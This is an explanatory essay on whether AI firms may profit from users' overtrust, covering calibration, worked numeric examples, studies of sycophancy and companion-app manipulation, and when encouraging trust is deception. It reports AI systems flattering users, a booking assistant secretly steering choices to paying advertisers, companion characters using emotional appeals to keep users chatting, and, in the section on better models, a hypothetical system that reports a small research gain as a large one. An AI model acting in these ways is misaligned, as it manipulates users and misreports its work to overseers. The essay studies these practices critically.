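# Whether AI developers may exploit users' overtrust in their systems

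## What overtrust is and how a firm can profit from it

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) is trusting an AI system more than its reliability, or the real aims of the firm behind it, would justify. It matters commercially because so many people now take advice from AI assistants, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, write documents and computer code, and run errands such as booking a trip. More than 1.2 billion people a week use ChatGPT, the best-known assistant, according to *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, an October 2026 announcement by its maker, OpenAI.

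A firm that sells an AI assistant can gain when people trust the assistant, because they may subscribe, ask more questions and hand over more decisions. If the assistant is as reliable as people think, nobody has much to complain about. But if people trust it more than its reliability warrants and the firm still gains, the firm may have exploited them, in the sense of taking unfair advantage of them. Showing that users benefit overall does not settle whether it did, since a person can gain from a deal and still have a fair complaint about its terms.

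### Trust and reliance

A person can trust a system without relying on it, because trust is an attitude and reliance means acting on the system's output. This distinction is standard in research on automated machinery. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives one of the most cited definitions of trust, as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something.

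Trust and reliance usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a student in a hurry may copy an answer she doubts. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either.

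Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust (Lee and See say "distrust") is trust below it. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

A user's trust has to match the system's reliability on each task. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, says that a lawyer can check in proportion to the risk only if she knows where the tool is strong and where it is weak. Someone who trusts an assistant equally for every task will probably overtrust it on some and undertrust it on others.

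Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation (*Augmentation or erosion?*). It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss things because no machine prompted them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes both errors in clinical work.

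Saying that a user overtrusts a system does not mean she is foolish or to blame, only that her trust exceeds what the facts support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust that is rational given the evidence from trust in someone who actually deserves it. A person who believes a firm's published accuracy figure may have good evidence, but if the figure is false, she still overtrusts.

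### Trust in competence and trust in aims

Philosophers usually define "trust" more narrowly than engineers do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most treat it as reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. In Annette Baier's influential account, the difference is that a trusted friend who lets someone down may have betrayed them, while an alarm clock that fails only disappoints its owner. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can really trust a machine, because machines have no motives and make no commitments.

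They may be right about the word, but that does not help the firm much, because the people behind the machine do have motives. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes this point and distinguishes two kinds of trust that users may place in the assistant, its developer, or both. Competence trust is trust that the assistant has the skills to do what people expect of it. Alignment trust is trust that the assistant and its developer have the right motives and commitments towards the user, so that the product serves the user's interests. Everett and colleagues report a similar split in psychology, between performance trust and moral trust.

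Either kind of trust can be excessive on its own, because a capable assistant may serve someone else's interests and a well-meaning firm may sell a poor assistant. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of misplaced alignment trust. A user thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books trips to suit her tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access to her.

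Checking the booking does little for this user. She can confirm that the hotel exists, the dates are right and the price is the one she saw, but she can't see the better hotel that the assistant passed over, or why it did so. Manzini and colleagues attribute this problem to information asymmetry, which means that the seller knows things about the product that the buyer does not. The developer knows what the assistant optimises for and which tests it has been through, while the user mostly has to guess. Gabriel and colleagues argue that medicine is different because doctors tend to share their patients' goals and work under a long tradition of professional norms. A developer also wants satisfied users, if only to keep them, but it wants revenue too, and these goals can conflict.

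### What overtrust costs a user

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) summarises research that models how users decide whether to rely on an AI system. A user's decision depends on how likely she thinks the system is to be right, how likely she thinks she is to be right herself, and what is at stake. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a mistaken belief about the system leads to a loss.

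Suppose an assistant gives the right answer 85% of the time, but its user believes the figure is 95%. She gains 10 from a right answer and loses 40 if she acts on a wrong one. She loses 3 whenever she checks an answer, but checking catches every error, so she avoids the loss of 40. She expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 per question if she doesn't check and 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5 if she does, so she doesn't check. At the true accuracy of 85%, she averages 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5 per question without checking, and would average 0.85 × 10 − 3 = 5.5 if she checked.

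| Average value per question | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| What the user expects (95% right) | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| What the user gets (85% right) | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Overtrust leaves her with 2.5 per question instead of 5.5, a loss of 3. She may not notice for some time, since most of the answers are fine.

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*. With a loss of 40 and a cost of 3, she should check whenever *p* is below 92.5%. She is harmed only because her belief is above that threshold while the true chance is below it. Had she believed 91%, she would still have overtrusted the assistant, but she would have checked and lost nothing. A user who would lose only 15 from a wrong answer has no reason to check unless *p* is below 80%, so the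 same inflated belief does that user no harm. An exaggerated claim can therefore do great harm to some customers and none to others.

The example also shows that accepting a wrong answer doesn't prove overtrust, although *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and the user knows it, her trust is calibrated and she should leave the answers unchecked, even though one in twenty of those she acts on will be wrong. If checking costs 7 instead of 3, even a user who knows that the assistant is right only 85% of the time does better not to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users defer more as an answer gets harder to verify, and some of that deference may be sensible. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers often measure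 trust calibration and appropriate reliance in much the same way, so a count of accepted errors needs careful interpretation before anyone holds it against a firm.

An average can also hide differences between questions. Suppose that the 85% is made up of easy questions, where the assistant is right 97% of the time, and an equal number of hard ones, where it is right 73% of the time. A user who can tell them apart will check only the hard ones and get 6.4 per question on average, against 5.5 for checking everything. A firm that publishes only the average therefore withholds information its users could have used, even though the figure is true.

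Users also lose money when they trust too little, so a firm does not help them by scaring them away from a good product. If the example is reversed, so that the assistant is right 95% of the time but the user believes 85%, she checks every answer and gets 6.5 per question instead of 7.5. If she thinks it is right less than 30% of the time, she won't use it even with checking, and she forgoes the whole 7.5. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them. Manzini and colleagues also worry about fairness, because distrust may be concentrated among older people, or in communities that earlier technologies left worse off, and these groups would then miss out on services that others enjoy. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) calls calibration the "productive middle ground".

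In the original example, the user expects 7.5 per question, so she will pay a firm up to 7.5 for answers that are worth 2.5 to her as she uses them. A user who knew the facts would check the answers and pay up to 5.5. At a price of 2, both users would buy, and the overtrusting user would still come out 0.5 ahead. At a price of 6, the well-informed user would not buy, while the overtrusting user would buy expecting to gain 1.5 and lose 3.5 instead. The product and the mistaken belief are the same at both prices, but at 6 the firm's only customers are people who are wrong about what they are buying.

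### Five things a firm may do

A firm may cause overtrust, increase it, leave it uncorrected, build a product whose sales depend on it, or sell access to it. People tend to call all of these "exploiting trust", and one firm may well do several at once, but they raise different moral issues. The differences are easier to see if the product stays the same. Suppose a firm sells a tax assistant that is right 85% of the time to users with the same stakes as in the example.

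The firm might cause the overtrust. Its customers have no view about tax software until they see the firm's advertisement, which promises 95% accuracy, although the software scored 85% in the firm's own tests. Manzini and colleagues list such inflated marketing among the reasons people expect too much of assistants. If the firm knew its test results when it wrote the advertisement, it lied about its product, and the lie would be just as wrong if the product were not an AI system.

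A firm might instead increase overtrust that already exists. Suppose customers believe, from press coverage, that such software is right 90% of the time. The firm makes no claim about accuracy, but it trains its assistant to drop its hedges and sound like a confident expert, and customers' estimate rises to 95%. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, assertive phrasing, citations and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy) can all have this effect. The public was already overconfident, but the firm's small addition caused all the harm, because customers who would have checked their answers at 90% no longer do so at 95%. However, clear and fluent answers are also easier to use, so a firm can raise trust in this way while only trying to make its assistant write well.

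Leaving overtrust uncorrected is harder to judge. In this case, press coverage alone has convinced customers of the 95% figure. The firm publishes the true figure in a technical document that hardly anyone opens, learns from a survey what its customers believe, and changes nothing. It has not lied or designed anything to mislead, so any complaint must be about its silence. The strength of that complaint depends on what the firm owed its customers and how easily it could have corrected their belief.

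The tax assistant's sales depend on overtrust when it is priced at 6 per question. Even if the firm printed the true figure on every page, it would still earn its money only from customers' mistake if they failed to take the figure in. At a price of 2, it could correct every customer and keep them all. A firm that knows no well-informed person would buy its product is in a different position from one that merely has some confused customers, even though an adult who has seen the true figure and buys anyway may have only herself to blame.

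When a firm sells access, a third party pays to reach people through a product they trust. The holiday assistant is the clearest case, because the airline's money changes what the user gets. Advertisements shown beside the answers need not change the answers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that they do not influence the answers and that the company wants to maintain the trust people place in ChatGPT for important and personal tasks. By the end of August, advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and by late October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

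If the answers are independent of the advertisements, users who believe so are right, and OpenAI has no overtrust to sell on this point. Advertisers buy a place next to something people trust, much as they do in a newspaper. A user might still extend some of her trust in the answer to the advertisement beside it, and the advertiser would then be paying partly for her mistake. It seems a good deal worse for a firm to tilt its assistant's recommendations towards whoever pays while users believe the assistant works for them, because the firm is then selling influence over their decisions.

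### Four questions to ask of any case

Ibrahim and colleagues sort the influences on over-reliance into features of the model, the design of the system around it, and the user's own habits and limits. A real case will often involve all three. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, can add to the trust by treating the output as authoritative. The law also has to divide responsibility among these causes. The European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that helps human overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes.

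A firm can know that users overtrust its product only if it knows how often the product fails and how often users think it fails. A developer will usually have some idea of the failure rate from its own tests, but it may have no idea what users believe unless it asks them. A firm that has measured both cannot plead ignorance. A firm that deliberately avoided asking has a weaker excuse than one that never thought to ask.

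A firm's gain depends on overtrust if its customers would not have bought at that price had they known the true figures. Many firms have overtrusting customers, nearly all of whom would still buy if they knew. The same test works for alignment trust, where the question is whether the traveller would still use the booking assistant if she knew who was paying it.

In the worked example, the user bears the consequences of her own mistake, but often someone else does. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. The lawyers had trusted the tool, but their client, the court and the opposing side also had a stake in the brief, and the opposing side had no say in which software the lawyers used.

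## The evidence that users overtrust AI and that firms gain

The worked example assumed that users overtrusted their assistant, but whether real users overtrust AI, and whether firms make money when they do, are empirical questions. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that people overtrust AI, at least when they can't find out whether its advice was right. The evidence that firms gain is much weaker. People like assistants that agree with them and say they would use them again, but the main studies do not measure what that is worth to the companies.

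### Following bad advice

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot to safety (*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, Georgia Tech). A hidden researcher steered a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led 42 volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. With some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. With several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the signposted door the volunteers had come in by.

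All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot during the emergency, including the half who had just watched it lose its way. People began to doubt the robot only in follow-up tests where it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers had expected the robot's mistakes to put people off. But the study was small, and its participants may have assumed that a university would not expose them to a real fire, so it is best read as an early warning.

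Alan Wagner, who worked on the fire study, later worked on a larger test of how people respond to advice in life-and-death decisions. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online to play drone operators. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say whether it had been an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's responses were random.

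In the laboratory, participants' first answers were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they switched in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%. Online, participants switched in 67% of cases. When the robot agreed, they became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was random and so wasn't evidence that they were right.

Switching makes sense for someone who thinks the robot is more likely to be right about a yes-or-no question and has nothing else to go on. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so their choices fitted their beliefs. But they had no grounds for those beliefs, because the robot had introduced itself as fallible and nobody ever saw it get an answer right.

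Human-like design accounted for little of this trust. Participants switched in 68% of disagreements with a robot that talked and gestured, and in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. This small difference matters when asking who caused the excess trust.

The experiment was only a simulation, the participants had no relevant training, and the task did not resemble real military targeting. The robot also answered at random, while real products are right much more often, so following their advice usually makes sense. Holbrook and colleagues showed that people will trust a machine even when its answers are random, but their results don't show how often users overtrust the assistants they use.

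### Judging an answer by its wording

A study of language models, the systems behind AI assistants, comes closer to ordinary use. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States questions that a model had answered, with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

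People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates for GPT-3.5 were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and those who felt they knew the subject did no better than the rest.

People were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study measured how often they had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. When they read the models' normal explanations, the figure was about 59% or 60%, where chance would give 50%. For the models' own internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, it was 75% to 78%. So those probabilities contained useful information about the models' mistakes that did not reach the reader.

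In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Phrases such as "I am not sure" made people less confident. When the researchers selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people judged more accurately how likely an answer was to be right and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that a developer can reduce overtrust by changing its assistant's wording, even without improving its accuracy.

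Better wording did not improve the answers that participants themselves gave in the multiple-choice experiments, though, because most of them knew too little to correct the model. A warning helps users who can check the answer or ask someone else much more than it helps those who can't.

The overestimate may be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to an assistant that does well on everyday questions would look overconfident on this set, even if her trust was appropriate for her normal use. This objection is weaker against the finding that people could hardly tell which answers were wrong.

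Newer models still have a calibration problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which commercial models were, on average, more confident than they were accurate. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. The test did not involve users, but a user who relied on such a model's stated confidence would trust it too much on hard questions, where she most needs a warning, and too little on easy ones.

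Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests why long, polished answers might gain readers' trust. A person who writes fluently about a difficult subject has usually had to learn it, so fluency is a reasonable sign of knowledge. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, so its fluency doesn't indicate knowledge the way a person's does. Maynard offers no new data for this hypothesis, but it fits the finding about longer explanations. People might also learn to discount AI's fluency, as they learned to discount advertising.

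### Distrust and learning from mistakes

Many people distrust AI, especially on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, found that some participants doubted a computer could understand right and wrong. One called the robot adviser "useful for intel" but did not trust its advice, and no participant mentioned following it blindly.

However, distrust protects users only if it changes how they act. What people write about their trust may be a poor guide to their actions, as it was with the AI moral advisers in the study that Everett and colleagues describe.

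People adjust their trust when they can see results. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which people sort factory items into good and faulty with a machine's help and learn the true answer after each decision. Studies of this kind have found that people are more willing to trust more accurate machines. People can also overcorrect. After a failure, trust drops quickly and recovers slowly, according to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI.

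Feedback seems to be the main reason the experiments disagree. Holbrook and colleagues never told their participants which answers were right, while the factory experiments always did. Everyday use includes both situations. A programmer whose code crashes learns within seconds that something is wrong, but someone who asks an assistant whether to leave her husband will never be shown the right answer. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people overtrust AI as a baseline. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people often trust a machine more than its reliability justifies and correct themselves if they can see its mistakes. The fire study is a partial exception, because some people followed the robot even after seeing it fail.

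### Why better models do not settle the matter

If AI keeps getting more accurate, overtrust will disappear for some tasks, because the trust people already have will eventually be justified. But users also check an assistant less as it improves, so more mistakes can get through even though the assistant makes fewer.

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and a user checks 80% of its answers, chosen at random. A new version is right 97% of the time, and she now checks only 10%. Assume again that checking catches every error.

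| Per 1,000 answers | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong answers she catches | 80 | 3 |
| Wrong answers she acts on | 20 | 27 |

She acts on more wrong answers than before, but she is better off overall. With the earlier stakes (a gain of 10 from a right answer, a loss of 40 from acting on a wrong one and a loss of 3 from checking), her average gain per question rises from 5.8 to 8.3, because she gets more right answers and spends less time checking. Checking less doesn't prove that she overtrusts the system, either. At those stakes she should check only when the chance of a right answer is below 92.5%, so she could sensibly stop checking the new version altogether.

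She now learns very little about where the assistant fails, because she catches only 3 mistakes in every 1,000 answers, down from 80. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 questions are of a harder kind, on which the new version is right only 80% of the time. She should check all of those answers, but at her present rate she will check about five and catch one mistake. A high average accuracy can therefore lead her to trust the assistant appropriately on most questions but overtrust it on a few, which may be the ones that matter most.

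More capable systems also take on work that is expensive to check. Suppose a company pays for an AI system to invent a better way of training its models. After many costly experiments, the system produces a small improvement but reports it as a large one. The company has nothing to compare the report with, and might have to repeat the experiments to discover the exaggeration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that commercial models were most overconfident on hard tasks, so exaggeration may be most likely in the work that is hardest to check.

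### What users like

Firms have a motive to encourage overtrust if users reward them for it. The best evidence that they do concerns sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers took the user's side. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

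Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply to their account of it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with one of two chatbots for eight turns. The researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues 2025, first version of the paper).

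After talking to the agreeable chatbot about their quarrel, people were more convinced that they were in the right, with average ratings 25% higher than in the other group. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated the quality of the responses 9% higher, trusted the chatbot's competence 8% more and its morals 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. These percentages compare average scores on rating scales, so they do not mean that 13% more people would use it again.

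Participants put more trust in the chatbot that took their side, which is hard to justify. The researchers had fixed both chatbots' verdicts before anyone described a quarrel, so neither verdict was evidence about who had behaved badly. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, however, so we can't tell how much of the difference in trust came from liking agreement and how much from resenting criticism. That matters to a firm deciding whether to tone down its assistant's flattery, because the firm probably wouldn't replace flattery with constant disapproval.

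In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, AI wrote all the replies, and the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more and said they were more willing to return to that adviser. But the label did not significantly change how much the reply swayed their view of the dispute. As with Everett and colleagues' moral advisers, people's doubts about the source did not stop it from influencing them.

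Ratings from real users support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The classifiers looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

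The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. When an assistant risked distorting a user's view of reality, it most often did so by agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely by making things up.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, but this was to be expected, since the researchers identified many of those cases by the users' expressions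 of regret. The pattern suggests that users give an assistant low ratings when they notice it has harmed them, but may rate it highly if they haven't noticed the harm.

This evidence also calls for caution. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user might have liked something other than the risky part. The classifiers also make mistakes. Above all, a thumbs up takes no effort and shows only what a user liked at that moment. The user might have liked a more careful answer just as much.

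Approval could still matter to a firm through training. Developers often train a model using a second program, called a preference model, that scores answers by what people tend to prefer. Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model on 360 prompts written to invite risky answers, and used it to select the best of up to 32 candidate answers to each. This barely changed the share of risky answers, so training with that preference model seems unlikely to reduce or increase them much.

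### What firms gain

Liking an assistant, using it more and paying for it are different things, and the evidence for each is weaker than for the one before. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they would use the chatbot again, but nobody measured whether they did, and none was a paying customer. The ratings of Claude do not show whether satisfied users stayed longer or bought subscriptions. Both studies therefore show a user preference that a firm might be able to profit from.

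De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured extra use of companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. These apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character and earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user, chat briefly with characters on six popular apps and say goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, the characters answered an average of 37% of goodbyes with an emotional appeal to stay, such as a complaint that the user was leaving so soon or a hint that they had something still to tell. Characters on the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, made no such appeals.

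The researchers then tested five such appeals on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. All five appeals increased use. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages when the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages when it said it had one more thing to tell them.

This is a real gain in use, but it isn't evidence that firms gain from overtrust. De Freitas and colleagues found that people stayed out of curiosity or wrote back in anger, not because they were enjoying themselves. The experiment measured neither trust nor revenue. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and to speak badly of it, so a firm that uses them to keep people on the app longer might later lose subscribers.

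Changes in the products are even weaker evidence. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of language models' answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. Fewer warnings could well raise trust, and assistants without them are probably more pleasant to use. But the study examined only the answers, so it doesn't show whether users trusted the models more as a result or whether any firm earned more. Some of the lost warnings may also have had little effect, since readers tend to skip a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

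Overtrust probably earns firms money in some cases, because a person who thinks an assistant is better than it is will presumably use it more and pay more for it, as the user in the worked example would. But it can also cost a firm money, because customers who discover the assistant's mistakes may leave and be slow to come back. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to ChatGPT in 2025 after public criticism. A firm is most likely to profit from overtrust when mistakes stay hidden, as they often do in personal advice, which is also when users have the least chance to learn from them.

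A firm could test whether its revenue depends on overtrust. It could show a random half of its customers how often the assistant is right on the tasks they use it for, check that they understood the figure, and compare subscription renewals in the two halves. If renewals barely differed, the firm could be fairly confident that its revenue does not depend on overtrust. If seeing the figure sharply reduced renewals among customers who had overestimated the assistant, the firm would know that part of its revenue depends on their mistake.

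## When encouraging trust is deception

A firm can profit from overtrust without deceiving anyone, for example when customers misread honest test results. If the firm made the results up, it deceived them. Much of what AI firms do to win trust falls between these two cases, and whether it counts as deception depends on what the firm communicated, believed and was trying to achieve.

### What deception requires

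Thomas Carson, a philosopher who has written about lying and business ethics, defines deception as intentionally causing someone to believe, or go on believing, something false that the deceiver does not believe. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception*, a review of Carson's 2010 book, lists related practices that he defines, including half-truths, spin and withholding information.

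On this definition, a firm can deceive people without knowing that its claim is false. Suppose a firm advertises that its tax assistant is right 95% of the time, but nobody there has tested it or has any view on whether the figure is accurate. If the figure is wrong and customers believe it, as the firm wanted, the firm has deceived them.

Unlike deception, lying requires a statement but doesn't have to succeed. On the standard definition, which Don Fallis examines in *Lying and Deception*, you lie if you say something you believe to be false and intend to deceive. Some philosophers think the intention isn't necessary. Carson's example is a student who denies cheating to a dean who already knows the truth. The student doesn't expect anyone to believe him, but he still seems to be lying. Carson thinks this is because the student guarantees that what he says is true.

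A firm that publishes a false accuracy figure presumably wants people to believe it, so it lies on either view. Carson's idea of a guarantee is still useful because it explains why a bluff in poker isn't a lie. Some people defend hard selling by saying that buyers expect bluffing too, but few buyers would take a published test result as a bluff.

### From lies to silence

A person can deceive without lying. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, gives as examples making true but misleading statements, acting in ways that convey a false impression, and withholding information to lead someone to a false conclusion.

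A firm could sell the tax assistant from the earlier example, which is right 85% of the time, in all of these ways. It might say truthfully that the assistant scored 95% on a test of 500 tax questions, without adding that the firm had picked easy ones. Customers would assume that their own questions were similar. Or the firm might tell a half-truth, which Carson describes as a selection of true facts that favours one conclusion and leaves out the facts against it. An advertisement might feature four employed customers whose returns were perfect and omit the software's poor record with the self-employed.

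Philosophers disagree about whether misleading someone is morally better than lying to them. Jonathan Adler has argued that it often is, partly because the listener chooses to draw the false conclusion and so bears some responsibility for it. Jennifer Saul disagrees. In one of her examples, a cook who wants to kill a guest with a peanut allergy uses peanut oil. When the guest asks about peanuts, the cook truthfully replies that he didn't put any in. His careful wording doesn't seem to make him any better than a liar.

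Saul's view seems right for advertising. People who see an advertisement can't question it the way a guest can ask about the oil. Large firms also test their advertisements on sample audiences, so they often know what conclusion people will draw.

A company can mislead people through a product's name or design without making any statement. A name also reaches people who never read the manual. Tesla called its driver-assistance system Autopilot, although the driver had to stay attentive at all times. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's ruling that this use of the name was misleading.

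Silence is the most disputed case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a lie requires a statement, so nobody can lie by omission. Philosophers disagree about whether merely keeping someone from learning the truth is deception. Carson's definition of deception includes intentionally causing someone to go on believing something false, so it covers some silences. It covers a firm that removes the true accuracy figure from its website so that customers won't find it, but not a firm that never thought to publish the figure.

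Sellers are rarely silent about a product's quality, because offering it for a purpose suggests that it is fit for that purpose. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, treats a sale as an implied claim of fitness. A firm that sells tax-filing software has therefore made a claim about the software's quality, even if its advertisements never mention accuracy.

### Aiming at a false belief and foreseeing one

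A firm may expect a design to give customers too high an opinion of its product, but choose the design for another reason. For example, it might remove hedges from its assistant's answers because people find them tiresome. Under Carson's definition, this is not deception, because the firm foresees the false belief but does not intend it. Ellin uses the term more loosely and allows for inadvertent deception.

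One way to tell whether a firm intends its customers' overtrust or only causes it as a side effect is to ask whether the firm's plan would fail if customers learned the truth. When the tax assistant costs 6 per question, nobody who knows its real accuracy would buy it. If the firm knows this and makes the assistant sound more confident to keep up sales, it needs customers to be mistaken, so their mistake is hardly a side effect. At a price of 2, informed customers would still buy, so the firm doesn't need to deceive them, though it may be careless about what they believe.

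This test has limits. A firm can depend on a mistake that it did nothing to cause or sustain, such as a false belief that comes entirely from press coverage. Depending on it may be wrong for other reasons, but it isn't deception. A firm may also mislead people for no commercial reason.

An AI system can mislead users through a feature that nobody chose. If a developer trains a model on people's ratings, and the raters like confident answers, the model may come to sound more confident without anyone deciding that it should. The developer has not yet deceived anyone. But once it learns from its own research that the tone misleads users, keeping the tone is a decision. The developer then intends the false belief if it keeps the tone because users who believe the answers buy more, but not if it keeps the tone because it doesn't know how to fix it without making the assistant worse.

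### A confident tone

Suppose the tax assistant answers every question with the same confidence, although it is right on 97% of easy questions and 73% of hard ones. Most of what it says is true, but customers still trust its answers to hard questions too much. Good human advisers hedge when they are unsure, so customers reasonably take an unhedged answer to be reliable.

People in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were better at judging a model's answers when the wording matched the model's internal probability. A developer that knows that probability and trains the model to sound certain anyway is withholding information its users need.

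However, not every overconfident answer should be called deceptive. The internal probabilities in that study were far from perfect, and a developer can't make an assistant admit doubts that it has no reliable way to detect. The case against a developer is much stronger if it had a version that hedged in the right places but rejected that version because people trusted it less.

### Human-like presentation

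Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to things that aren't human. Placani (2024) argues in *Anthropomorphism in AI* that it is part of the hype about AI, by which she means exaggerating what AI can do. Even the name "artificial intelligence" attributes a human quality to a machine. Placani also calls anthropomorphism a fallacy, as when someone concludes that a robot is friendly because it waved.

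One of Placani's examples is a study in which health professionals compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to 195 patients' questions. They rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with less than 5% of the doctors'. Placani objects that empathy involves sharing another person's feelings, which a chatbot can't do. But the raters may have meant only that the answers were kind, which they could think without any false belief about the chatbot.

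Hype also differs from deception, because people can exaggerate sincerely. Placani cites a 2022 remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". If Sutskever believed it, he didn't deceive anyone, even if he was wrong. An advertisement with the same words would be deceptive if the people who approved it thought they were false.

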